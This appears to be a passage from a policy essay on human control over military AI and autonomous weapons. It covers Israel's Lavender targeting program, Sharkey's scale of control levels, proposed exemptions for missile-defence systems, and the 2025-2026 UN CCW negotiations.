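Israel's use of computer-generated targets in its war in Gaza is well documented. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes Lavender, an Israeli military program that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The program apparently looks for patterns in data on people the army already suspects, then searches the rest of the population for similar people. Officers reportedly set the score above which someone can become a target. A book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests possible grounds for suspicion, such as sharing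 a chat group with a suspected militant or repeatedly changing phones.

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the AI program marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks. One officer reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. By this account, the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence, even though it knew the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

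In a reply to *The Guardian*, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It said that analysts must verify targets independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target. UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about targets.

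Outsiders cannot settle the dispute. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concedes that nobody can fully check the reports unless the army opens its systems. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, but it cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". That description is hard to reconcile with the army's denial. The army's reply also covers only what the rules require and does not state how long analysts take.

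On the officers' account, Lavender belongs between Levels 2 and 3, because the program produced a list and officers approved the names on it. On the army's account, analysts do their own work with help from a database, which is closer to Level 1 or 2. The program does not attack by itself in either account, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon and a ban on Level 5 would not affect it.

The conditions give a clearer result. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name does not meet the fourth condition, and checking that a target is male is hardly active participation in judging whether he is a fighter. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while at two hours per name the same list would take 37 officers a year of full-time work. An army could find that many officers, but it would have far fewer new targets each day.

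Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool that tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, reportedly often a family home. It judged phone location too inaccurate to establish that a specific person is there. An officer who relied on the tool would lack the awareness that the first condition requires, however long they deliberated. Human Rights Watch also argues that scoring a population creates a presumption that some people are military targets, although the law presumes that they are civilians. Sharkey raised the civilian presumption only against Level 4, but this objection applies to a list that a human still has to approve.

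Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that when officers approve thousands of targets in seconds, their signatures are very little evidence of who is being killed or why. He cites the army's figure of 15,000 targets attacked in the first 35 days of the war, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. According to an Israeli newspaper account he repeats, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked at a cabinet meeting two days into the war why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. If that account is right, the pressure for speed came from the top of the government, and better screens or more training for analysts would not have removed it.

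The pace was similar in the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports more than 1,000 strikes on targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir's software. The total reached 13,000 within a month, and former officials thought the people behind the systems might be unable to keep up. Many teams can work at once, and planners may have studied some targets for years, so there may have been time for deliberation even at one target every 86 seconds. To apply the fourth condition, an investigator would need to know how long someone spent on each target and what evidence they saw.

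## How others revised the scale and what states adopted

Sharkey rejected Level 3 in April 2018, but in May he co-wrote a report that accepted it as a minimum. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Amoroso, Sauer, Sharkey and two others, advised the German government on what limits to set for its own armed forces. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Green party, published it. The report reprinted Sharkey's scale and repeated his warning that people at Level 3 tend to accept whatever the computer proposes. It then recommended that German weapons should not go "beyond level 3".

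Their advice is inconsistent. The summary recommendation calls for a person to deliberate about a target before starting any individual attack, which is Level 1, but the detailed list that follows permits Levels 1 to 3. They do not explain the lower minimum, though it would have suited Germany. Its armed forces reportedly ran their MANTIS air-defence guns at Level 3 most of the time, with a person approving every attack. Level 3 was also compatible with Germany's 2015 statement to the CCW, in which it rejected only a decision to use force "taken solely by an autonomous system".

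### Weapons that shoot down missiles

MANTIS also shows why it is hard to apply one standard to every weapon. It protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, which may land seconds after the radar detects them, so an operator who had to deliberate about each one would usually be too late. The American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome do similar work. According to Amoroso and colleagues, several governments feared that a treaty against autonomous weapons would deprive them of defences they already had.

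Sharkey had known about this problem for years, and the German report cites his 2014 work when it introduces these weapons, which it calls SARMO ("Sense and React to Military Objects"). It places them at Level 5 because people hardly ever have time to veto a shot in an emergency, and being able to switch off the whole system is not the same as being able to veto each attack. It then exempts them from the ban on Level 5.

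The exemption covers only weapons that fire solely at munitions, and only when nobody has time to intervene. The weapon must operate from a fixed base or a ship, in uncluttered surroundings where the risk to civilians is very low. Operators must watch it constantly and be able to shut it down quickly, and engineers must make it nearly impossible for troops in the field to use it against other targets.

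The five authors worried about a small and technically easy extension. A computer that tracks a mortar round can also calculate where it was fired from, so an army could let it fire back immediately. But the attackers may have set up the mortar in a residential street and fired it by remote control. The authors therefore wanted a commander to assess first whether there was a lawful target there, and whether attacking it would be necessary and proportionate.

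The exemption also depends on the weapon identifying munitions correctly. A rule allowing automatic fire only at missiles would not have saved the Tornado that Patriot misidentified as a missile. Such errors are less likely with mortar rounds, which are small and follow a predictable arc. Patriot can attack crewed aircraft, so it would not qualify under the German report's criteria, and its record suggests that it should not.

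### Different rules for different weapons

In 2019 Amoroso and Tamburrini, a lawyer and a philosopher who were two of the five authors, turned the single exemption into a general method in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a paper for ICRAC. They credit Sharkey with the scale and thank him for his comments on an earlier version of the paper. They think most previous proposals went wrong by applying one formula to every weapon and every use. Such a formula might be so strict that it bans defensive guns whose lawfulness hardly anyone disputes, or so loose that it lets a drone pick its own targets in a city.

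They start with the purposes of human control. A person should be able to stop a malfunction from harming civilians. Someone must be legally answerable if an attack breaks the law. And decisions about people's lives should belong to a moral agent, which a machine is not. To serve these purposes, weapons would need Level 1 or 2 by default, and states could agree on exceptions through "if-then" rules. Each rule would set the level of control based on the weapon's task, where it operates and how it works.

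| Situation | Level required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed exception | 1 or 2 | Default |
| Planners chose the target in advance | At least 3 | The operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed |
| Areas without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert | At least 3 | The operator can check for people who are wounded or surrendering |
| Purely defensive systems such as Phalanx, Iron Dome and MANTIS | At least 4 | They protect occupied sites or vehicles from shells and rockets |
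| Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms | Strong pressure towards 1 or 2 | Their behaviour is harder to predict |

Level 5 would never be acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini had to reword Level 4 to include the defensive systems. In Sharkey's version, the program selects a target and a human has "restricted time to veto". In theirs, the program "selects and engages targets" under a supervisor who can override its choices and abort the attack. The new wording omits the time limit, which was one of Sharkey's main objections to Level 4, but it doesn't give a supervisor any more time when a shell is three seconds from landing. In a footnote, Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that some defensive functions may be too fast for a person to follow. They suggest a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles.

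MANTIS is at Level 3 if judged by its routine use, Level 4 if judged by the supervisor's formal power to abort, and Level 5 if judged by what anyone can do in an emergency. A treaty that used the scale would have to specify which criterion applies.

The exceptions at Level 3 have a different weakness. An operator who only confirms that nothing has changed since the planning stage will nearly always find that the computer is right, which encourages automation bias. Amoroso and Tamburrini hope to counter this with training and with weapons that can show operators the information behind a proposal and the reasons for it. But they acknowledge that deep neural networks in 2019 were mostly unable to provide such explanations, so a weapon that relied on one would generally fail to meet this requirement even if its operator worked at Level 2.

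The British Brimstone missile was a borderline case. In one mode, the operator marks out an area and the missile searches it for armoured vehicles. The missile can't loiter, so nobody would fire it without good reason to think there were targets in the area, but it still selects which vehicle to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini refused to make an exception for this mode. But they count a salvo fired at one particular line of tanks as Level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a person has already chosen the whole group. An artillery shell aimed at an ammunition dump would qualify for the same reason, although nobody can recall it.

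They also report that the original Brimstone could only search for targets on its own, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a version that operators could guide to a target by laser. This is useful evidence because the air force wanted a person to pick the target even though it was not campaigning for a ban.

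### Intention, planning and certification

The United States also rejected a single standard in its August 2018 paper. Amoroso and Tamburrini agree, but they want states to negotiate the exceptions, whereas US policy leaves the choice to the American military. The United States judges a weapon by whether it helps carry out the intention of its commanders and operators. If it does so reliably, an operator who approves each shot may add only delay and mistakes. But commanders form their intentions before launch, and those intentions may not cover a school bus that arrives afterwards.

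The case for the Dutch "wider loop", which locates human control mainly in the planning of an attack, is stronger than its critics acknowledge. Planners may have days to work with maps, intelligence and legal advice, while an operator at a screen may have a minute. If deliberation is what matters, much of it happens before launch. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for targets that planners already know about, and their first exception at Level 3 depends on it. They object to the wider loop for weapons that look for targets of opportunity, because planners can't deliberate about a particular target before it has been found. They quote a Red Cross statement of March 2019 that rejects both the wider loop and the American language about intention as inadequate under IHL.

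Mary Cummings, whose Tomahawk experiment was Sharkey's main evidence, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from human error. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued for "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. In her view, if people under pressure make poor decisions about targets, requiring a person in every attack may not protect civilians, and governments would do better to insist on rigorous testing of the weapon. Sharkey's evidence doesn't rule this out, because people's poor record at supervising computers is a reason not to rely on supervisors as well as a reason to give them more time. But certification is only as good as the match between the tests and the war, and Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles were a poor match for conditions in Iraq.

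### The conditions and the draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), dated 18 December, is a detailed draft of what an agreement might contain. States had provisionally accepted its wording, on the understanding that no part was final until they had agreed on the whole. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to ensure it. The table compares the draft with Sharkey's five conditions.

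| Sharkey's condition | Nearest provision in the draft | What the draft leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the target area | Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects | Knowledge of the area when each attack begins |
| Ability to react to change | The weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention | A duty to watch for changes around the target |
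| Active mental participation | A human assesses the legal obligations; interfaces are understandable; states reduce automation bias "as much as possible" | A human part in each attack |
| Time to deliberate | None | Any requirement for time |
| Means to stop the attack | Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation | A guarantee that a person can stop the weapon |

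Because of the "and/or" in the last provision, a drone that destroys itself after six hours would comply, even if nobody could call it back before then.

The draft also regulates weapons that Sharkey would ban. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, which is essentially his Level 5. Under the draft, states should limit, among other things, the number of engagements that a weapon "can undertake autonomously", which implies that some are allowed. The description excludes Levels 2 and 3. The draft's measures against automation bias would therefore not cover a program like Lavender, whose suggestions officers reportedly approved in 20 seconds, although Sharkey's argument about approval applies most directly to such programs.

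In other respects the draft is broader than Sharkey's conditions. It prohibits the use of a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It would confine weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and it covers legal reviews, accountability and incident investigations. But the prohibitions are firmer than the measures on human control, which states "should" take.

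### How much of this comes from Sharkey?

The clearest examples of people using Sharkey's scale come from his colleagues. He co-wrote the German report, and Amoroso and Tamburrini, both ICRAC members, had worked on it with him. The report and Amoroso and Tamburrini's own publication both cite the scale. People close to Sharkey found it useful, but they had to change his verdicts to apply it to real weapons.

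The GGE draft does not cite Sharkey, and most of what it shares with his paper has other possible sources. In 2013 Article 36 asked for adequate information and a positive human action. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, as well as human supervision with "timely intervention and deactivation", and the draft has nearly the same list. ICRAC used the phrase "control by design" in its statement of April 2018, but Amoroso and Tamburrini trace it to a report published that March by another group, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons.

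The draft's reference to automation bias looks more like Sharkey's influence, since he made that problem central to his case in Geneva and may have helped bring it to diplomats' attention. The wording alone isn't enough to establish that he did, because psychologists and engineers had been writing about automation bias since the 1990s, and by 2025 it was a standard topic in work on military AI. Time to deliberate, the most distinctive condition in his paper, is the only one with no counterpart in the draft.

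### The agreements of September and November 2026

The GGE spent most of 2026 turning the draft into a final report. UNODA lists a version circulated on 7 July and a revision of 3 September, the day before the session ended. On 1 September, Bonnie Docherty delivered Human Rights Watch's statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). She urged states to keep a paragraph with much the same measures on human control as the December text, and to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

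The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. In a UN transcript, the chair of the preparatory committee for the next Review Conference describes the result as "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature". The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, describes the text as defining these weapons and as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

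The text kept both control and judgement, but delegates had moved from "human judgement and control" towards "control and human judgment", the phrase Türkiye used in its closing remarks. In the second version, "human" describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that a timer or a geographical limit built into the weapon counts as control. Support for the word "meaningful" had also been declining, and a side event that week had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

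In a UN transcript of the session, Türkiye's delegate says that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. A government that takes this view can accept the report without accepting that a person must be aware of the target area and take part in each attack. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticised the report for the opposite reason, that it did not fully reflect the progress states had made, but still considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

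The CCW's Review Conference made the next decision in November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

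The conference president, Julien Thoni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the last night of bargaining in more detail, relying partly on what delegates told him about the closed meeting. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By his account, a text on the screen at about 2 a.m. would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both the verb and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by 3.30.

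The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". States have not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding, and under the consensus rule any one of the CCW's 128 members can block a binding one. Thoni expects states to work out over the next two years of talks which weapons IHL already forbids and which ones they can regulate.
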